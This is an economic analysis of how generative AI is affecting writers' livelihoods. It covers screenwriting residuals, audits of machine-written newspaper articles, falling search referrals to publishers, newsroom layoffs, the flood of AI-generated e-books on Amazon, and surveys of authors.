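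The pay figures are also hard to reconcile with screenwriters' fear of being hired only to rewrite machine-written drafts for a lower fee. Such work should have reduced what each screenwriter earned, but average earnings rose by 10% over the three quarters, from about $183,000 to $202,000, before adjusting for inflation. Studios might have raised the average by using AI instead of hiring the lowest-paid writers, but cutting back on risky scripts by unknown writers would have had the same effect.

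### Residuals and buy-outs

Residuals help test whether AI is behind a fall in writers' income, because most of them are payments for old work. AI can't have reduced the number of episodes people wrote for a sitcom that ended in 2015. If residuals fall as well, writers must be losing income for some other reason.

Writers received $330.7 million in streaming residuals in 2025, less than the year before. *Streaming Residuals Drop for First Time as Secondary Market Sputters*, WorldPing's summary of a Variety report, links the drop to a weaker market for old films and series. Total residuals were $535.5 million, 18% below their 2022 peak after inflation, according to Фильм Про. Payments for reruns on broadcast television and cable had been falling for more than a decade, but for years the growth of streaming had made up for it.

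Residuals for programmes made for streaming services were the exception, and rose to $77.8 million. Their annual growth after inflation still slowed from 38% between 2020 and 2023 to 13% after the strike, although the strike had won writers a better formula and a bonus for popular shows. To earn the bonus, a show needs viewing equivalent to 20% of the service's American subscribers within 90 days. The A.V. Club's *Only 4% of streaming output qualifies as a hit*, citing Bloomberg, reports that 4.4% of the streaming shows released in 2025 qualified.

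British screenwriters often receive no residuals when they work for a streaming service. Writers interviewed for Sun and Hunter's *The Screenwriter’s Conundrum* described the buy-outs that these services typically require. The payment is usually 100% to 145% of the initial script fee, and the writer gets nothing more even if hundreds of millions of people watch the series over the next decade.

Writers who accept these terms may have spent years developing a project for little or no money, and a payment now is worth more to them than residuals that might never arrive. Refusing can also mean losing the job. The services keep their viewing figures secret, so writers and their agents can't easily work out how much they are giving up, and the interviews can't show how much British writers have lost overall.

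Sun and Hunter also found that streaming services prefer established writers for their expensive series, so most of the new work goes to them rather than to beginners or mid-career writers. The long-running television series where many of those writers would once have learned the job are becoming less common. Sun and Hunter worry that Britain will eventually run short of experienced screenwriters. Economists who study AI and apprenticeships predict the same shortage, but streaming services' commissioning habits could cause it even without AI.

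## Machine-written text and jobs in newsrooms

Newspaper employment has followed its earlier trend too closely to show whether journalists have lost work to AI. They could lose work because publishers have an LLM write articles, or because readers get their answers from a chatbot or from the AI summary above Google's search results. Researchers can look for machine-written articles with detection software and for lost readers in traffic records, but it is harder to connect either to a particular dismissal.

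### How much of the news is machine-written

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They ran each article through Pangram, the detection program used in the fiction experiments. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning some passages looked machine-written and others human, for a total of 9.1%.

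Small papers used AI far more than large ones. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The share was over 15% at two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but under 1% at Hearst. AI use was highest in articles about weather (27.7%), science and technology (16.1%) and health (11.7%), and lower in those about crime (5.2%) and war (4.3%). It was also much higher in articles in other languages, mainly Spanish (31%), than in English (8%). Machine translation probably doesn't explain this, because when the researchers translated English articles with an LLM, Pangram was usually less likely to flag the translations.

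These patterns suggest that AI has replaced less reporting than the 9.1% figure implies. Generating a weather report from forecast data probably saves a reporter very little time. Only 1,453 of the 34,608 writers in the sample, or about 4%, had any flagged articles, and more than half of those writers mostly published mixed ones. That looks more like reporters polishing their drafts with a chatbot than publishers doing without reporters. But 36% of the 1,453 relied mostly on text that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated.

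At the big national papers, many of the people using AI aren't journalists. In the summer of 2025, the AI detector Pangram flagged AI use in 4.6% of opinion pieces in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, but in only 0.7% of their news articles. Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, and politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates. The rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%.

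Newspapers seldom tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles from 200 different newspapers and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two banned it.

The researchers also checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated and 100 that it labelled human-written. They found at least one invented or unsupported claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones. Correcting those errors would have taken an editor's time and used up some of the money saved on writing. The newspapers published the articles with the errors in them, so some newspapers were evidently saving on editing too.

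### How far to trust the detector

Some of the researchers who ran the audit work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, so the detector's error rate needs scrutiny. The company says it wrongly flags about one human-written news article in 100,000. Russell and colleagues ran a tougher check on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT to write one. Pangram flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 190 articles in the main sample, roughly 1% of the 17,059 it flagged. The rate could be higher for small papers, whose routine notices are more formulaic than a national newspaper's opinion pages, but false alarms are very unlikely to account for most of the 9.1%.

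A rival program, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of a set of human-written articles and 78.4% of a set of AI-generated ones. If it agreed equally often across the whole sample, GPTZero would flag about 8.6% of articles as AI-generated, so the two programs differ more on which articles are machine-written than on how many.

Missed AI text is harder to estimate, and it could matter more. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages and estimated, after correcting for false alarms and misses, that about 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Chavda and colleagues (2026) used one of the same detectors without such a correction and flagged 10% of English-language pages in July. The samples also differ, but language can't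 explain the lower Pew figure, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. The 9.1% figure for newspapers in 2025 is also uncorrected, so the true share may have been higher.

AI text has probably become more common in newspapers since then. Visokay and colleagues found that it spread across the web almost twice as fast after January 2025 as in the two years before. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested detectors on 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026. The latest version of Pangram had flagged 188 of them. The researchers assembled these articles to compare detectors, so 19% isn't a reliable estimate for newspapers in general.

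AI use may be much lower in other countries. In *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), a purpose-built classifier flagged about 2.5% of articles from three Turkish news outlets, with no clear rise between 2023 and January 2026. However, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 40 human-written articles would produce the same result even if nobody had used AI.

Even a perfect count of machine-written articles wouldn't measure job losses, because publishers can add such articles to what their reporters already produce. Russell and colleagues found one publication, Argonaut, that consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters. It had no newsroom jobs to cut, but it could still take readers from newspapers that employ reporters.

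### Readers who never reach the newspaper

Google introduced AI Overviews, its AI search summaries, in May 2024. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised field experiment in which the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%. Users who saw the summaries were no more satisfied with their searches. Because the experiment assigned the summaries at random, a slow news month or a change in people's interests cannot explain these differences.

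Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of websites, has the best record of what has happened to publishers. Its data showed that search provided 19% of traffic at 565 British and American news sites in July 2025, up from 15.5% in January 2019, Search Engine Roundtable reported. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's decline.

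Publishers have replaced many of the lost page views. Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*, reported that search's share of page views fell from 21% to 12% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while overall traffic held up. That implies page views from search fell by about 43%, close to the 40% fall in Google referrals. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reported growth in direct visits, clicks from one page of a site to another and links shared in private messages. These page views also carry advertisements, but most come from people who already know the publication. Search also brings in new readers, some of whom later subscribe, so the full loss may take years to appear.

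Other figures look much worse, but they start from months with unusually big news. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* that visits to the 50 largest American news sites fell by 37% between July 2024 and July 2026, and CNN's search traffic fell by 61%. A chart in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows that visits to top news sites fell by 30% between November 2024 and August 2026. In July 2024, Joe Biden left the presidential race and a gunman shot Donald Trump, and the presidential election was in November. Traffic would have fallen from those peaks even without AI summaries.

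Referrals from chatbots accounted for less than 1% of publishers' page views at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), even though referrals from ChatGPT had more than tripled in a year.

The damage depends heavily on how much a publisher relies on search. If a newspaper gets 21% of its page views from search and loses 40% of those, its total falls by about 8%. If a travel guide gets 70% from search and loses 60% of those, its total falls by 42%. Chartbeat figures reported by Neowin suggest that small publishers have suffered most. Over two years, search referrals fell by 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, 47% for medium-sized sites and 22% for those with more than 100,000. Many small sites aren't newspapers, but local papers that are little known outside their town are probably vulnerable for the same reason.

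Media leaders in a Reuters Institute survey expected, on average, to lose another 43% of their search traffic within three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. The 280 respondents, from 51 countries, planned to put more effort into video and into original reporting, which requires journalists.

### How large publishers responded

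Publishers could respond to AI by blocking chatbots from their articles, publishing more text or hiring fewer writers. Zhao and Berman (2025) studied all three in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*. They later revised the paper and retitled it *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*.

Their main sample is 30 large publishers, including CNN, the New York Times and the Guardian. They combined SimilarWeb's estimates of daily visits from October 2022 to July 2025 with Comscore's browsing records from a panel of American households. The household records matter because website totals can include visits by automated programs. They also used archived copies of the publishers' pages, and job advertisements collected by Revelio Labs.

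Traffic to these publishers did not collapse when ChatGPT came out, but in the six months after August 2024 it fell by about 13% relative to the 100 largest retail websites. Those six months include the Christmas shopping season, so the comparison with retailers could make news sites appear to do worse than they did, but the presidential election should have brought news sites extra readers.

About 80% of the publishers blocked OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training models or answering questions. Publishers do this by adding a line to a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages crawlers should leave alone, though compliance is voluntary. Because publishers began blocking in different months, Zhao and Berman could compare those that had started with those that would start later.

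Blocking crawlers seemed to reduce publishers' traffic. In the first version of Zhao and Berman's paper, total visits fell by 23% after a publisher started blocking, and visits by people in the household panel fell by 14%. In the revised version, which uses three separate traffic datasets, the loss is about 7% of weekly visits. Zhao and Berman suggest that publishers who block crawlers appear less often in AI answers, so fewer people are reminded of them.

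The loss of links from chatbots can't by itself explain a 7% decline. Most of these publishers began blocking in 2023, and chatbots still provided less than 1% of page views two years later. Zhao and Berman found that publishers rarely changed the rules for other crawlers at the same time, and never for search engines, which rules out those changes as the cause. But publishers chose when to block, and those that acted early may have had other reasons to expect a decline. The estimates also vary by publisher size. Among mid-sized publishers in a larger sample, visits rose by about 60% after blocking, which is too large an increase to be a believable effect of blocking crawlers.

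The publishers added buttons, forms and advertising technology to their sites rather than large amounts of text. The number of article elements on their pages fell relative to retailers' pages, although the evidence for that fall is weak, and the Internet Archive recorded no growth in new article addresses. These findings fit the newspaper audit, in which the largest papers had the fewest machine-written articles.

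### Why job advertisements are not jobs

Zhao and Berman also compared job advertisements for editorial roles, such as writers, editors and producers, with those for other roles at the same publishers. Hiring fell in both groups after the pandemic boom, but more slowly for editorial roles, so their share of all advertisements rose. After November 2022, each publisher posted about 7.6 more editorial jobs a month than the trend in its other jobs would predict.

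The 7.6 figure is less informative than the rising editorial share. If a publisher's monthly job advertisements fell from 40 to 20 for non-editorial roles and from 20 to 10 for editorial ones, the editorial fall would be smaller by 10 advertisements, even though both had halved. The editorial share would stay the same, so a rise in that share is better evidence that publishers weren't singling out writers.

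Even so, an advertisement shows that an employer wants to hire someone, but not how many people already work there. If a newspaper dismisses ten reporters, then advertises two jobs and fills them, it has eight fewer reporters but has added two advertisements. If unhappy reporters leave more often, the paper may advertise the same job twice in a year without growing. It might also advertise a job and never fill it, or give the work to freelancers without advertising. Zhao and Berman acknowledge that labour demand differs from employment.

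The comparison also can't detect most of the harm from lost traffic. If search referrals collapse and a publisher cuts hiring by a third in every department, the estimated effect is zero because editorial roles do no worse than the others. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that large publishers were replacing writers with LLMs by mid-2025, but it doesn't show that journalists' jobs were safe from AI. The data also end before the sharpest fall in referrals.

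### What employers have said about their cuts

The most direct example of replacement involves proofreaders. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) reports interviews with engineers at news organisations, one of whom said their employer had built its own version of ChatGPT and fired some proofreaders as a result. The engineer also pointed out that the organisation remained responsible for whatever the LLM wrote, and that people are easier to hold accountable than a chatbot. This is one anonymous account with no numbers, but it describes the sort of work an LLM can take over most completely, since checking spelling and grammar doesn't require contacting sources.

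Job cuts at Business Insider are linked to AI through a loss of readers. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* attributes the company's decision to cut 21% of its staff to a 55% fall in search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025. AI can't have caused all of that fall, since ChatGPT didn't exist for the first seven months and Google's AI Overviews were available only in the last year. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026, after what the article quotes as the "decimation of search traffic".

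AI's role is less clear in the layoffs at McClatchy, which owns 29 American daily newspapers, including the Miami Herald. The company laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026. An anonymous person close to the decision told the New York Times that the layoffs were about "business performance in some areas", not AI. Two months later, executives told staff that local journalism was no longer a viable business and that the company had to rebuild itself around AI to survive, according to a recording of the meeting reported in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026).

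McClatchy's chief operating officer, Jeff Dorsey, described an "AI-native operating model" that would automate "non-core as well as core functions" and provide cash "to keep the business afloat". The company is also launching four websites that carry AI-generated articles and sponsored content about true crime, the coastal South, camping and college sports. A Sacramento Bee reporter told the Columbia Journalism Review that AI had been part of the company's plan "for quite some time".

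Both routes may have contributed. The executives said McClatchy's newspapers had lost 39% of their unique visitors and 17% of their paying digital subscribers in a year, which would have led to cuts at most companies. Lost search traffic could explain much of the drop in visitors, though Keierleber doesn't give a breakdown. McClatchy also has heavy debts and had been cutting costs aggressively since a hedge fund bought it in 2020. It might have dismissed many of these journalists even if LLMs had never existed.

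AI has not taken over the work they did, either. According to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), the News Tribune in Tacoma lost the reporter who covered city hall and local schools, and the Tri-City Herald lost its only Spanish-speaking reporter. A website about camping doesn't do either reporter's job, so in this case AI competes with local reporters mainly for the company's money.

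McClatchy dismissed 10 of 18 reporters and three of four editors at the Idaho Statesman. In an email announcing the layoffs, the company's head of local news promised to invest in journalism that is "differentiated, consequential and difficult to replicate". Economists would advise a newspaper to do this when routine text becomes almost free, but the cuts left the Statesman with a staff of nine to produce such journalism.

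## AI-written books and the market for fiction

Few novelists have a salary, so they rarely lose a job to AI. They lose income if readers choose machine-written books instead of theirs, or if so many new books appear that readers never find theirs. Both are most likely in Amazon's Kindle store, where anyone can publish an e-book without an editor's approval.

### Three times as many new books

*How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the number of new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to 300,000 a month in late 2025. The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel counted them by searching Amazon's listings in 30 categories, month by month.

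In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the May version of their study, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) estimated how many of the books contain AI text. They ran 1,000 words from the free preview of each of 48,193 randomly chosen e-books through Pangram, the detector used in the newspaper audit. It flagged almost none of the books released before 2023, but the share rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. At 300,000 releases a month, 60% is 180,000 books a month.

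A calculation that doesn't use the detector gives a similar answer. If people had kept publishing 120,000 human-written books a month and all the growth since 2022 came from AI, the AI share in late 2025 would be (300,000 − 120,000) ÷ 300,000, or 60%. Reimers and Waldfogel did a similar calculation for every month and found that the result stayed close to the detector's estimate. This suggests that the detector is fairly accurate and that AI books haven't reduced the number of human-written ones.

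Non-fiction grew the fastest. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, and 5.3 times as many self-help books. *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the detection company Originality.AI flagged 63% of more than 2,000 religious books published on Amazon in the previous year as probably machine-written.

Some people now publish at a rate that would be hard to reach without AI. In the January version of their study, Reimers and Waldfogel collected every e-book released in eight narrow categories, such as romantasy and US travel. The tenth most prolific author each year published about 20 of these books until 2022 and more than 100 in 2025. One author had 456 titles, which had received 37 customer ratings in total.

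### Most of the new books have few readers

Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings, adjusted for how long a book had been on sale, to measure how widely people read it. Books with AI text received 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. Their average score was also lower, at 4.22 stars against 4.46.

Most of the gap in readership comes from which authors use AI. In the eight narrow categories, more than 40% of the books by authors who debuted after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by returning authors. Among returning authors, the less successful used it more. When the same author published books with and without AI, the AI books still had fewer readers, but the gap was 35% to 40% as large. This smaller gap also shrank between 2023 and 2025, apparently because the models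 improved.

In categories where releases grew faster, the 200 most popular new books in each category each month were no more popular than before. Below the top 200, a book at a given rank had more readers than earlier books at that rank. Some argue that more books will bring more surprise hits, but for that to be true the top books would have to become more popular, and they had not by 2025.

Reimers and Waldfogel have lowered their estimate of how much readers benefit. In January 2026 they calculated that LLMs could eventually raise consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by a quarter to a half. In the May version they were able to separate AI books from the rest, and they estimated the gain at 0.4% for books released in 2023, 3.3% for 2024 and 7.2% for 2025. The January figure was a long-run projection, so the estimates aren't strictly comparable, but the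 May figures are better evidence of what has happened so far.

### Established authors publish more, but may sell less

Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced established authors. Authors who debuted between 2010 and 2022 have published more since 2024 than earlier trends would predict, given how long they had been publishing. In the latest version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel add that these authors' output of books written without AI has held steady.

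That finding is about output, though, and a novelist can publish more while earning less. If she used to make $20,000 a year from two books and now makes $12,000 from three, her output has risen by half and her income has fallen by 40%. Many authors also keep writing for very little money, so steady output is weak evidence of steady income.

The model behind the 7.2% estimate implies that human authors lost some readers. In the model, people choose one of the year's new books or none of them, and a number from the economists' earlier research determines how readily they swap one book for another. The reported gains imply that AI books accounted for about 12% of the reading of 2025 releases and raised the total by about 7%. Human-written books therefore lost about 5% of the readers they would have had without AI (1.072 × 0.882 ≈ 0.946). At the lowest and highest willingness to swap that Reimers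 and Waldfogel tried, the losses are about 3% and 9%, respectively. These losses depend on an assumption about readers' behaviour, so they are a rough guide.

Total book sales alone don't show whether AI books are displacing human-written ones. If total sales rose by 5% and AI books took 12% of the total, sales of human-written books would still fall by about 8%. Total sales could also fall without any displacement, because people might simply be reading less.

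### Sales of self-published novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues audited 14,419 genre novels, and one of the five biggest publishers gave them daily estimates of copies sold on Amazon. The 20% of novels with more than 25% AI text accounted for 12.1% of early sales and 11.3% of early revenue. Their share of all sales in the sample grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

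A few of these books were very successful. The highest-earning one made $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year, before Amazon's commission, and one author's eight AI books made $1.7 million.

The 20% figure for novels is much lower than Reimers and Waldfogel's share for e-books in general, but the two studies counted different things. Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books with practically no sales, where AI text is probably most common. Fiction also contains less AI text than most non-fiction, and the 20% is an average over more than three years. Another 17% of the novels had some AI text but no more than 25%.

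That 17% is less reliable than the 20%, because a single flagged passage was enough to put a novel in the 17% group. Pangram reports a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. If that rate applied separately to each of 200 passages in a novel, about 8% of entirely human-written novels would have at least one wrongly flagged passage. But false alarms are very unlikely to push a novel over the 25% line, and nearly 1,000 of the novels were more than 90% AI text, according to Rogelberg.

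The most widely reported result is that the number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. That fall exaggerates AI's effect. The sample includes only novels released since January 2023, so every book in the first quarter was new, while many on sale in 2026 were two or three years old. Books usually sell best soon after release, so revenue per book would have fallen even if nobody had used AI. Because the sample excludes older novels, the 8.9-fold growth also doesn't mean that readers are spending nine times as much on self-published fiction.

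Revenue per selling book over the first three months on sale is a fairer measure. It fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases, even for novels with no AI text, so the decline was not merely the result of poorly selling AI books pulling down the average. The exception was the fantasy, supernatural and horror genre, where revenue per human-written book rose by 35%. AI text reached that genre last and was least common there, which is consistent with AI having caused the losses elsewhere.

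But the timing fits less well. Revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI text was already spreading, and then fell in 2025. A change in readers' tastes could also explain one exception among eight genres. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of ratings per human-written book stayed roughly constant after 2022. Both results could be right, since Reimers and Waldfogel sampled all kinds of e-books and measured readership instead of revenue. If novelists cut their prices to compete, for example, their revenue would fall even if they kept all their readers.

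Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that novels without AI text held 88% of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the least AI, and 63% in those with the most. This difference is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because AI books will take more of the top places as they make up more of the books on sale, even if no human author sells fewer copies.

The sales figures set a rough upper limit on direct displacement. AI-heavy novels made up about 20% of the sample's sales in the spring of 2026. Even if every buyer would otherwise have bought a human-written novel in the sample, those novels would have lost only about a fifth of their potential sales. The percentage loss across all fiction would be smaller, because the sample leaves out older novels and nearly all traditionally published ones.

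### How a subscription pool spreads the loss

About half of the e-books in Reimers and Waldfogel's January sample were available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee and borrow as many books as they like. Each month, Amazon sets aside a pool of money and divides it among authors in proportion to their share of all the pages subscribers read.

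The numbers in the table are invented. The author starts with 400,000 of the 200 million pages read in a month, or 0.2%, and the pool is $1 million.

| What happens | Pool | All pages read | Author's pages | Pay per page | Author's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI books | $1 million | 200 million | 400,000 | 0.5 cents | $2,000 |
| AI books appear, but nobody reads them | $1 million | 200 million | 400,000 | 0.5 cents | $2,000 |
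| Subscribers switch a fifth of their reading to AI books | $1 million | 200 million | 320,000 | 0.5 cents | $1,600 |
| Subscribers read 50 million pages of AI books on top of their usual reading | $1 million | 250 million | 400,000 | 0.4 cents | $1,600 |
| The same, but Amazon increases the pool by a quarter | $1.25 million | 250 million | 400,000 | 0.5 cents | $2,000 |

In the fourth row, the author keeps all her readers but still loses 20% of her income. This couldn't happen with ordinary sales, where an extra purchase of someone else's book costs her nothing. Amazon can prevent the loss by adding money to the pool, and would have a reason to do so if AI books brought in more subscribers.

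Chakrabarty and colleagues found some indirect evidence of dilution. In genres with more Kindle Unlimited titles, human-written novels' lead in share of sales over AI-heavy ones was 8.5 percentage points smaller. However, they couldn't separate borrowing from purchases, and the genres differ in many other ways.

The romance author Coral Hart believes Amazon's algorithm favours authors who release a book at least once a month, according to a Guardian report cited in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). Hart also knows of authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters. If those authors switch to an LLM, the ghostwriters lose their fees immediately, however well the books sell.

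### Retailers' limits and disclosure rules

In September 2023, Amazon began limiting self-publishers to three new titles a day, Publishers Weekly reported. It changed the limit to ten a week in 2025. Since 21 September 2026, the limit has been two new titles per format per week (Holloway, 2026, *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*).

The new limit still allows 104 e-books a year. Hart reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250 per novel, so the limit would have cut that output roughly in half. It would hardly affect most other people who publish AI books. Even the most prolific authors in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample released only dozens of books a year, and much of the total volume of AI books comes from many people who each stay well below the limit.

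Amazon also requires self-publishers to declare AI-generated text. Under Amazon's *Content Guidelines*, text that an AI tool created counts as AI-generated even if the author edited it heavily. Authors don't have to declare that they used AI to suggest ideas or correct their own text. But Amazon doesn't show customers these declarations, as Reimers and Waldfogel point out, so readers who would pay more for a human author can't use them to find one.

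The e-book company Kobo has gone much further. *Kobo rejeita centenas de milhares de livros* (Lopes, 2026) reports that the company rejected almost half of the books submitted to its self-publishing service in 2025 because of AI use. Holloway puts the share at 45% and reports that Kobo's Michael Tamblyn described the policy as putting writers first, partly because it leaves his staff more time for human authors. Rejecting AI books protects those authors from dilution more effectively than a weekly limit does, provided that Kobo can distinguish AI books from human ones, but an author whose book it wrongly rejects loses all her sales there.

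### Publishers back away from suspected AI novels

In March 2026, the publisher Hachette cancelled the American release of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and withdrew it from sale in Britain after accusations that Ballard had used AI to write it. Ballard denied this, Rogelberg reported. In the autumn, a Quebec publisher cut ties with a first-time novelist over a similar accusation, according to McGrath (2026) in *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated*.

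In both cases, the publisher had taken on the book before deciding it was a liability. Publishers have a financial reason to be careful as well as a reputation to protect. Reimers and Waldfogel note that American copyright covers AI output only where a human author has determined enough of the expression, so a publisher might be unable to stop others from copying an LLM-written novel. Publishers also face pressure from authors, 70 of whom, including Colleen Hoover and Dennis Lehane, signed an open letter in June 2025 asking them to pledge never to release machine-created books. By April 2026 the letter had 448 signatures from authors and others in the industry.

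Publishers have no agreed way to check manuscripts. Alana Wilcox, editorial director of the Canadian publisher Coach House Books, told McGrath that the company asks writers to be open about AI-generated material because it considers detection tools unreliable. Pangram's error rates are lower than this suggests, but a publisher judging one author can't tolerate mistakes as easily as a researcher studying thousands of books. Orna Ross, director of the Alliance of Independent Authors, raises the question of due process for accused writers in Lynch (2026), in *The detection wars*. A novelist who loses a contract over a false accusation loses income because of AI, even if no reader chose a machine-written book over hers.

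### Genre fiction and literary fiction

Genre fiction looks more vulnerable than literary fiction, because many of its readers want another book like the last one they read. According to the January version of Reimers and Waldfogel's study, BookAutoAI, a company that helps people generate books, recommends romance and thrillers and rates literary fiction as poorly suited to AI.

Amazon's release figures partly support this. Between the busiest months of 2022 and 2025, new releases grew 3.1-fold in romance, 2.9-fold in mysteries and thrillers, and 2.5-fold in science fiction and fantasy, but only 1.3-fold in "literature and fiction". But that last category contains much more than literary novels. Pangram also flagged a slightly smaller share of books in romance than in literature and fiction, so the faster growth in romance isn't clear evidence of heavier AI use.

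Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the books more directly by examining their wording. They looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a very large sample of web pages, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture", from an AI book. These phrases made up 41.6% of the text in the top-earning AI-heavy novels and 37.2% in top-earning self-published novels without AI text, but only 19.1% in novels that had won or been nominated for major literary awards.

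By this measure, human-written genre bestsellers are much closer to AI novels than to prize-winning novels. The measure doesn't capture plot or quality and can't show that readers would accept one book in place of another. But if AI novels compete mainly with genre fiction, they threaten novelists such as full-time romance writers, who typically earn far more from their books than literary novelists do.

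## What writers report in surveys and interviews

Sales figures and job counts rarely show why a client stopped commissioning work. They also miss cases like a novelist whose books sell as well as ever but who has lost the copywriting that paid her rent. Writers can report both, so surveys and interviews fill some of these gaps. They are less useful for measuring the size of AI's effect, because respondents volunteer and must judge for themselves what caused their losses.

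### Income lost and income feared

Bernoff (2025) conducted the most detailed survey, *A.I. and the Writing Profession*, with the agency Gotham Ghostwriters and relied on sponsors to circulate the questionnaire. Of the 1,481 people who completed it, 1,190 were writing professionals, such as content marketers, journalists and ghostwriters, and 291 were fiction authors. Four in ten freelancers and small-agency staff said AI had reduced their income. The American Society of Journalists and Authors (ASJA), more than 100 of whose members took part in the survey, reports in *AI is Affecting Independent Writers’ Work for Worse* that nearly half of the freelancers said AI had reduced demand for their work.

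Clementine Collett of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy surveyed 258 published British novelists and 74 literary agents and publishing staff between February and May 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 39% of the novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income.

The 39% figure includes lost work outside fiction, so it doesn't show how many novelists had sold fewer books. Collett said that many authors rely on freelance copywriting or translation, and that this work was "rapidly drying up". 90% of the novelists had traditional publishers, so few were selling mainly through the self-publishing services where AI books are most common. Some described harm to their books, including Amazon titles under their names that they hadn't written, and bad reviews that mixed up the characters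 and looked machine-written.

The Society of Authors, a British trade organisation, sent an earlier survey to its 12,500 members and some other authors in January 2024, and about 800 people replied. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators had already lost work to generative AI. Literary Hub's *More than a third of translators think they've already lost work* adds that 22% of all respondents had used generative AI in their own work.

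| Survey | Date | Already lost income or work | Expect losses | Use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoff | Autumn 2025 | About 40% of freelancers and small-agency staff (income) | 73% of writing professionals (fewer opportunities within five years) | 61% of writing professionals |
| University of Cambridge | February to May 2025 | 39% of novelists (income) | 85% of novelists (income) | 33% of novelists |
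| Society of Authors | January 2024 | 36% of translators, 26% of illustrators (work) | 65% of fiction writers, 57% of non-fiction writers (income) | 22% of respondents |

In every survey, many more writers expected losses than had already suffered them. Just over half of the Cambridge novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. These answers are good evidence of how worried writers are, but not of what will happen. The 2025 results don't show whether the 2024 forecasts were right, because different people answered different questions.

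Two well-known authors' organisations have produced less evidence on lost income. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects money for British writers when people copy their work, had by far the largest survey response, from 13,574 members. But the results that Publishers Weekly reported were about AI training, and 77% of respondents didn't know whether AI companies had used their work. The Authors Guild describes its 2023 survey as its last on income, and that survey covered 2022, almost all of which came before ChatGPT's release.

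### What writers use AI for

Bernoff's survey asked how often writers used AI tools "for writing, editing, or research", so the 61% includes people who ask ChatGPT instead of Google and doesn't mean that most writers have a chatbot write for them. Among the users, 71% replaced web searches with AI at least sometimes and 72% asked it for titles or headings. About 63% had it generate text that they then edited, and only 7% published its text without much editing. The novelists who used AI mostly used it to look things up, and 97% of all the novelists were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels.

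AI use varies widely between trades. It was highest, at 84%, among "thought leadership" writers, who write articles presenting executives and consultants as experts. Among journalists it was 44%, and about half of those users had AI generate text for them to edit, so about a fifth of the surveyed journalists sometimes started from machine-written text. In the audit of American newspapers from the summer of 2025, detection software flagged an article by only about 4% of writers. The surveyed journalists may have been keener on AI than most, and many did not work for newspapers. The audit may also have missed some AI text, because heavy editing can hide it from a detector.

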